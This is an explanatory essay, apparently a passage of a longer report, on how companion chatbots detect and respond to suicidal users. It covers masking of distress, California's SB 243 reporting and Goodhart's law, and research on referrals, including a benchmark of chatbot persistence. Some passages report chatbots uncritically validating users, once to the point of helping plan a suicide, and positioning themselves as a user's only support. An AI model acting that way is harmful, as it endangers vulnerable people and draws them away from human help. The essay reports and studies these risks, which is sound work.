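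Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt and colleagues describe it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury announces a rule for sorting people into two groups. The Contestant then changes people's features wherever a better result is worth the effort. For instance, a lender that favours applicants with several bank accounts will attract people who opened accounts only to qualify. The Jury's score is the share of people it sorts correctly after these changes, so it needs a rule that still works once people have reacted to it.

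Finding such a rule can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues proved that, when the effort of masking can follow any pattern, no efficient method can always find a rule close to the best unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the Jury knows which group everyone belongs to. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, it can be just as impractical to find a rule that no small adjustment would improve. These results concern worst cases and don't prevent a developer from building a useful detector. A more practical difficulty is that developers don't know who is truly at risk or how much effort masking takes each user.

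In the game, people also know more than chatbot users do. The Contestant sees the rule, but users have to guess it, and they may not notice that a detector has improved unless they see more banners or hear about it from others. Someone in despair may not weigh consequences at all. The 70% in the example illustrates a possible reaction, and no study has measured a real one.

Developers face a related problem, described by Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A team rewarded for its overall detection rate would prefer the new detector because 82% is better than 77%, and it might not mean to mislead anyone. Open disclosures are easier to collect and label than masked ones, so they tend to make up most of the tests. A test of only open disclosures would not show the loss of 34 people who have stopped disclosing.

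### What California will count

California will soon publish numbers that could lead readers to make this mistake. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, operators (anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available in the state) must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online.

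In each report, the operator must state how many crisis referral notifications it issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. The operator must also describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and for preventing certain chatbot responses about it. One person who sees ten notifications adds ten to the total.

An earlier version of the bill would instead have required operators to report how many times they detected suicidal ideation and how many times a chatbot brought the subject up, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Operators would also have faced regular independent audits. A count of detections would have been closer to what people want to know, since it does not depend on whether the company chose to show a notification, but it would also have missed masked distress.

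It is also unclear which companies will report. The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thinks general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can fit that description. If a large company first decides that the law does not cover its chatbot and later starts reporting, the state total could jump even if the number of people at risk stayed the same.

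Adam's Law, a major revision of the surrounding law that the governor signed on 10 September 2026, leaves the reporting rule unchanged. It amends the section on referrals but not the section on annual reports, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its requirements start on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

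From then on, an operator that identifies a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Children with linked accounts must also be told in advance that a parent may be notified.

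Telling children about alerts in advance is fair to them, and an unexpected one could destroy their trust. But a teenager who is afraid of a parent will also learn what not to say. Because the notices start in mid-2027, a fall in crisis referrals between the 2026 and 2028 reports might partly be due to teenagers becoming more guarded.

### Why a falling count is ambiguous

Suppose the number of people a chatbot detects falls by about 10% in a year. The table shows two ways this could happen, using the 90% and 20% sensitivities from the first example.

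| | First year | Next year, if fewer people are at risk | Next year, if more people mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk users | 300 | 270 | 300 |
| Lower-risk users | 1,200 | 1,080 | 1,200 |
| Masking rate, high risk / lower risk | 50% / 10% | 50% / 10% | 80% / 16% |
| Detected | 1,161 | 1,045 | 1,048 |
| High-risk users missed | 135 | 122 | 198 |

The published counts would be almost identical whether the service had fewer people in danger or had just as many and the detector missed 63 more of those at high risk. A rising count is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that more people are suicidal or that more suicidal people feel able to say so.

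A count can also change because the company updates its model. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, the most persistent chatbot repeated its referral after an average of 9.94 out of 10 refusals, and the least persistent after 0.01. If operators counted every referral in a chatbot's replies, the same user, refusing ten times, could add about eleven to one company's total and one to another's. The newer version persisted less than the older one in all five pairs compared, so an upgrade could reduce a company's count even if its users didn't change. A company that counts only banners would avoid this problem, but its total would depend on how soon a banner can reappear.

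False alarms can affect the number of flags even more. Among a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk, reducing the share of users not at risk who are wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.9% would remove about 1,000 flags. That is more than eight times the drop in the table, and it would not be evidence about anyone's suicidal thoughts.

Legal and commercial pressure can also affect how many crisis referrals companies issue. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives operators a reason to issue a referral whenever they are in doubt. But a company that fears headlines about suicidal users has a reason to issue fewer. The law sets no target, but people will compare companies by their totals once the Office of Suicide Prevention posts them. The totals could then become a less reliable measure as companies try to influence them, an effect known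 as Goodhart's law.

Reports under AB 1988 would be similarly hard to interpret. From 2028, operators would report every crisis expression they detected, along with the length of each pause and the action that followed. If few users made a second statement within 72 hours of the warning, the figures would not show whether the warning had calmed them or led them to keep quiet.

To tell the explanations apart, the state would need information that doesn't depend on the detector, such as an anonymous survey of users. SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not specify any. It also limits the annual report to the items it lists, so a company would have to publish its number of users or its detector's sensitivity to masked distress elsewhere.

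The audits required by Adam's Law could provide better evidence about children. The first are due by 1 January 2029, or before an operator first releases a chatbot if that is later. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Auditors must describe how the operator tested its safety measures, but the public will see only a high-level summary. An auditor could ask whether those tests included children who hide their distress, although the law does not require it.

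## Making open disclosure less costly

A company can reduce masking by limiting the unwanted consequences of disclosing distress, without making its crisis detector less sensitive. Most of the changes below affect how the chatbot replies, and two affect who else becomes involved. None requires the chatbot to give out dangerous information, which it should withhold no matter how open the person is.

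### Asking a question first

Asking what an ambiguous message means before showing a hotline number spares a novelist a false alarm and invites a person at risk to talk instead of handing them off. People also have less reason to censor an ambiguous remark if the only response is a question.

Clinicians regard a chatbot's failure to ask about suicide risk as a serious fault. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli, Chekroud and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 conversations to validate a safety test called VERA-MH. They almost never faulted a chatbot for failing to notice a possible risk. But in 53% of their ratings of how the chatbot confirmed the risk, they saw a high potential for harm because it had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

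People can answer a question untruthfully, which is its obvious weakness. Koko, an app where users post about their problems and support each other, questioned everyone whose post its classifiers or moderators had marked as a possible crisis. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied 1,580 of these users in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*. About a third did not say they were in crisis. Of these, 281 replied that Koko had misread them and 264 that they had written about someone else.

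Koko contacted everyone again a few hours later. Among those who responded, 41% of the people who had said Koko misread them and 48% of those who had said the post was about someone else reported using a crisis service. Some may have contacted a service on a friend's behalf. But the researchers suspect some denials were inaccurate, perhaps because people feared the police or wanted to manage alone. Denying a crisis for fear that Koko would call the police would be masking.

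A chatbot should accept a reassuring answer without treating it as proof that the user is safe. If the user says they are writing a novel, for example, it can keep helping with the novel and mention once that help is available if any of the story is personal. If someone says outright that they are in immediate danger, the chatbot should ask about their safety and give a referral in the same reply.

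### Saying in advance who will find out

Some people mask their distress to avoid an intervention that would never happen. A short notice at sign-up could explain when staff may read a conversation, what triggers an alert, who receives it and what that person sees. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* covers part of this, but only people who look for it will read it. The users and professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed also wanted chatbots to explain their limits before refusing.

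A chatbot's honesty about its limits seems to matter to the people most likely to need it. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked AI users with mental health problems to rate seven qualities of a reply, honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first, at 4.46 out of 5. Emotional warmth came last but still scored 3.99. Some participants had used chatbots that promised confidentiality, and those who reported this more often also tended to rely on AI more. Promising confidentiality might well reduce masking, but it would betray users' trust if staff could read the conversation.

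An accurate notice could also make people more guarded, because someone who had never thought about staff review would learn of it just before deciding whether to confide. A notice wouldn't reassure people who, like many of Knorr and Ammerman's participants, rightly expect contact they don't want.

If a company's alerts frighten people for good reason, the company would have to change the alerts. It should still publish an accurate notice, because people are entitled to know before they write who might read their words.

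### Acknowledging before referring

A person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take an immediate phone number as a sign that the conversation is over. Responding to what they said before giving the number shows that the chatbot has understood, and makes the referral part of the conversation. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues most favoured this order.

A stock sentence of sympathy is unlikely to be enough. In the same survey, 81% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and those who received them more often also reported more negative outcomes. One participant felt worse when ChatGPT forgot what they had told it. The acknowledgement has to address the person's specific situation, or it will read like part of the hotline message.

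Acknowledgement can also turn into agreement. Interviewed by Frances (2025) for *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who has had suicidal thoughts herself, warned that chatbots keep people engaged by validating and agreeing with them, which can end with a chatbot helping to plan a suicide. The survey gives her some support, since uncritical agreement was more strongly linked to negative outcomes than any other chatbot behaviour. A chatbot can recognise that a night has been unbearable without agreeing that nothing will ever improve.

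These findings concern preferences and correlations. Researchers could test whether the order matters by randomly putting either the acknowledgement or the referral first, then comparing how many people go on to say more about their suicidal thoughts.

### Staying after the user says no

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, by Subigya Nepal and colleagues, is the most detailed test of what happens after a referral. In September 2026 the researchers ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, 2,550 in all. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined each referral with one of ten fixed replies, used in order, starting with a preference to keep talking to the chatbot. The user stopped refusing when a chatbot's response contained no referral, or after the tenth refusal.

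The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten remarks and questions about medieval history. This part of the script tested whether the chatbot would return to the referral unprompted.

Every conversation contained a referral, nearly always in the first reply, and 73% of first replies also included a question about the user's safety. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the referral after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

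The table shows six of the chatbots. The first and last columns give shares of conversations, and the middle two give shares of the replies that followed a refusal.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
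| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98.4% | 100% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 83.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |

A chatbot can refer someone to help and also keep talking with them. GPT-5.6 Luna usually did both, and it also asked about safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe or offered to continue, which resembles what one professional, speaking to Tang and colleagues, described as the AI hanging up.

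Models also sometimes came back to a referral after dropping it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never repeated a referral right after the user refused it, but in about three-quarters of conversations it returned to the subject once the user had moved on to medieval history. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never returned to it.

Chatbots sustained 1.26 more refusals after a statement of intent than after a passive wish to be dead, and the odds that they would refer again after the change of subject were about ten times higher. But the number of refusals depended much more on which chatbot the user chose than on how much danger the user described.

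Newer versions persisted less than the ones they replaced, but the drop was large only in OpenAI's two pairs, where the average fell by about half. Gemini's Flash line stayed near the maximum and both Claude lines stayed near zero. The researchers could not tell why persistence fell.

With several of these chatbots, people who mask distress only to escape repeated hotline messages already have much less reason to do so. If they openly decline a referral once, the referrals stop, at least for a while, and the conversation continues. Inventing a character would gain them little and would hide their risk from the chatbot. Gemini 3.7 Flash responds to an open refusal with another referral, so masking still has an advantage there.

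People can benefit from this only if they know about it. Someone who gave up arguing with an older model may still be hiding their distress from a newer one that would have accepted a refusal. People who want to avoid even a single referral also still have a reason to mask.

The test also did not include consumer app alerts, which people may fear more than a referral. Declining a hotline number would not stop an app from alerting a parent, so a teenager who fears that alert has as much reason to mask distress as before.

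All the users were simulated. They had no age or history and, unlike real people, never explained their refusals in detail or changed their minds. A language model coded the replies, and a researcher who checked 100 of them agreed with 91% of its judgements. The results are good evidence of how chatbots respond to this script, but they cannot show whether a real person would feel safer, say more or contact anyone.

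### Asking what stands in the way

People may refuse crisis help because they fear the police, have no phone, or regret an earlier call to a helpline. If they explain why, the chatbot can respond to that reason. Someone who has openly explained a fear also has less need to let it make them hide their distress.

Chatbots seldom ask why a user refuses outside help. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots urged the user to seek outside help after a refusal in 8,818 replies, and asked what was stopping the user in only 173 of them (2.0%). The most persistent chatbots repeated the referral and the least persistent dropped it, and both behaviours leave the reason for the refusal unknown.

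Two randomised trials have tested whether addressing these reasons leads more people to contact help. Koko ran one in 2017 with the 1,580 users described above, whom it had assigned to groups when they joined. Everyone saw a list of crisis services. Koko also asked the intervention group how likely they were to use one, and only 22% answered "very likely".

Koko then asked the rest what might stop them, and they could choose more than one reason. About 53% just wanted to chat, 43% did not want the police called, and 31% felt their thoughts were too intense. For each reason, the app offered a short message that took the concern seriously and corrected common misconceptions. The message about the police, for example, explained that fewer than 1% of calls to a crisis line lead to an emergency visit.

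At follow-up, 48.9% of the intervention group reported having used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. But only 41% of participants answered. If none of the others had used a crisis service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person using a service for about every 23 in the intervention group. The results were also self-reported, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko.

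The second trial had a less encouraging result. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited visitors to the Dutch helpline's website who had taken an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. The 1,222 people they randomly assigned all had severe suicidal thoughts and were not very likely to contact the helpline. Each chose a reason for being unlikely to contact it from a list, most often that their problems weren't serious enough.

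Half of them then received a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from a person who had sought help and from counsellors. The other half received the website's general advice. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those with a tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those with general advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who received the tailored message did rate themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 out of 5, compared with 2.55), but the researchers could not check whether they did.

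The different control groups may help explain why only Koko's trial found an effect on behaviour. Koko did not ask its control group about barriers, while both Dutch groups had to name one. If the question itself encourages people to reconsider, the Dutch trial could not have detected that, because everyone answered it. In Koko's trial, the choice of concerns people read about made no detectable difference, which fits the idea that asking mattered more than the wording of the answers. But the trials also measured different outcomes. One measured clicks within minutes, and the other used people's reports of what they had done several hours later.

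Neither trial measured whether people became more open. Koko studied only people whose posts it had already detected, and in an earlier check its classifiers found 64% of the crisis posts. The Dutch participants had just answered direct questions about suicidal thoughts. The trials therefore missed anyone who had hidden their distress from Koko or avoided the Dutch test.

Asking about barriers can also pressure people, and any reassurance offered has to be true. A message that police visits are rare could be false in another country, or for a chatbot that contacts the emergency services itself. Some barriers are practical problems rather than misconceptions. The caregiver surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues needed someone to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and information about hospitals would not have provided that.

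Koko's researchers deliberately left out one common reason, that people felt they were not in danger and could cope alone. The researchers could not know who was right and did not want to dismiss anyone's judgement. A chatbot can ask more questions than a menu of buttons can, but it also cannot be certain who is right.

### Choosing whom to contact

How hard it is to disclose distress depends partly on who will hear it. Someone who dreads a phone call may be willing to text, and someone who doesn't trust professionals may trust a sister. A chatbot can offer a few contacts and let the person choose.

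Koko's users showed a fairly clear preference for crisis text lines over suicide hotlines. In the intervention group, 18.5% reported using a text line and 5.2% a hotline, and the gap was similar in the control group. These users were mostly young people already using a messaging app, so others might choose differently. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggested that a friend or relative may also be easier to approach than a professional.

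A choice helps only if the options work. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, describes a test of 29 chatbots in which most gave emergency resources but many could not give accurate information about them. Whiteside says that thinking narrows in a crisis, so too many options could also overwhelm a person. If the danger is immediate, one clear step is better than several options, though the person should still be able to ask for another.

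A trusted contact feature extends this choice to alerts. Users decide while calm who should be told if they are in crisis, so they can leave out a relative they fear. In OpenAI's announcement of its version, Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, argued that naming someone in advance can make it easier to reach out when it matters. The suicide prevention expert Holly Wilcox told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to every user before any emergency.

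OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when someone is writing about suicidal thoughts. Suggesting it then is better than never mentioning it, but the offer arrives just as an alert has become a real possibility. A frightened user might see it as a warning about what will happen if they continue.

Even a well-timed offer will not suit everyone. People who turn to AI because they don't want to burden anyone are unlikely to name a friend to receive alerts, and some have nobody to name. Others may name a friend but later hide their suicidal thoughts to spare that friend a worrying message, so the feature could increase masking among the people who signed up for it.

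A company could test this by randomly choosing which new users to invite to add a trusted contact, then comparing everyone invited with everyone who was not. Comparing users who have a trusted contact with those who don't would not be enough, because people with close friends are more likely to enrol.

### How far should a chatbot persist?

Most of these changes make a crisis intervention less insistent, which would worry many clinicians. The clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues saw a high potential for harm in 15% of their ratings on guiding people to human care because the chatbot named no specific 24-hour crisis service. In another 10%, they did so because it had not encouraged the user to seek both professional help and a trusted person. The rating scheme already treated referral as good practice, so these figures are not independent evidence for it.

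Whiteside wants chatbots to connect users with other people, and to push harder for human contact as distress increases. She also wants them to repeat that they are machines. But in a letter to OpenAI and other companies, her coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience also urged developers to avoid carceral, or coercive, responses such as police visits. Someone can want chatbots to persist with referrals and still want fewer of the consequences that people fear.

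The strongest reason for chatbots to keep referring users elsewhere is that a chatbot might become a person's only support. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg told only ChatGPT how bad things were. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, the chatbots that dropped referrals soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots encouraged them to keep talking to the AI were somewhat more likely to use it in place of human support. The survey can't show whether the encouragement or the reliance on AI came first, but a chatbot's offer to stay with the user can clearly do harm in some forms.

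Referrals also have limits. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of services for people with suicidal thoughts, includes a study of 376 callers to the US crisis line. Of the callers whom counsellors referred to mental health care, 44% used it. That is worthwhile, but these people had already been willing to call, and more than half still did not follow the referral. Repeating a crisis line number to someone who has refused it nine times seems unlikely to do better.

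Ajmani and colleagues argue that turning to a chatbot in a crisis is a way of seeking help, even if it is not the most effective one. A chatbot that only sends the person elsewhere may discourage them from taking that first step, but if it never mentions anyone else, they may not seek help beyond the chatbot.

Nepal and colleagues conclude that it is still unknown how persistent a chatbot should be. They find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but the most persistent chatbot did poorly too. They suggest borrowing from gatekeeper training, which teaches ordinary people to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it. Persuasion here includes working through whatever makes getting help difficult.

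On present evidence, the most sensible response when someone refuses help is to keep talking, ask once what makes help hard to accept, and suggest a smaller or different step. The chatbot should return to the subject later in the conversation, or sooner if the danger grows. It should also say that it cannot replace other people. If someone says they are about to act, it should urge immediate human help, even if they have already refused it. These recommendations reflect a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and a trial could prove them wrong.

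### A trial that measures openness

A trial of masking could recruit adults who report in a confidential survey that they use a chatbot and have had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Recruiting through a crisis detector, as Koko did, would miss people who mask their distress, the group the trial most needs to include. Half the participants would get the chatbot's usual response to signs of risk, and half a version that asks first, acknowledges what they say, continues the conversation after a refusal and asks about barriers. Both versions would provide crisis resources and withhold dangerous information.

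After a month, researchers independent of the company would ask participants whether they had suicidal thoughts while using the chatbot, whether they hid or understated those thoughts and why, and whether they contacted anyone for help. The company should not be able to link these answers to an account, or people might mask their distress in the survey too.

Random assignment would also make the number of open disclosures easier to interpret. In a large enough trial, the two groups should start with similar levels of risk, so a clear difference in disclosure would probably come from the chatbot.

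The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose 59% of participants in the usual group hid something, as in Knorr and Ammerman's phone study, and the new version reduced this to 49%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need answers from about 390 people per group who had experienced suicidal thoughts while using the chatbot. If only 41% responded, as in Koko's trial, they would need to start with about 940 such people per group.

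Researchers would have to track suicide attempts, emergency care and time spent with other people, as well as openness, before calling the new version a success. An independent board should be able to stop the trial early. If participants confided more in the chatbot but saw their friends less, the clinicians' concern would be justified.

Koko's users had agreed only to general terms that allowed research, and the app changed what they saw without asking them about this study. A trial of masking should ask for explicit consent, even though some people who fear being monitored will refuse. When people refuse, researchers could invite them to answer one anonymous question about why, and so learn a little about those who fear monitoring.
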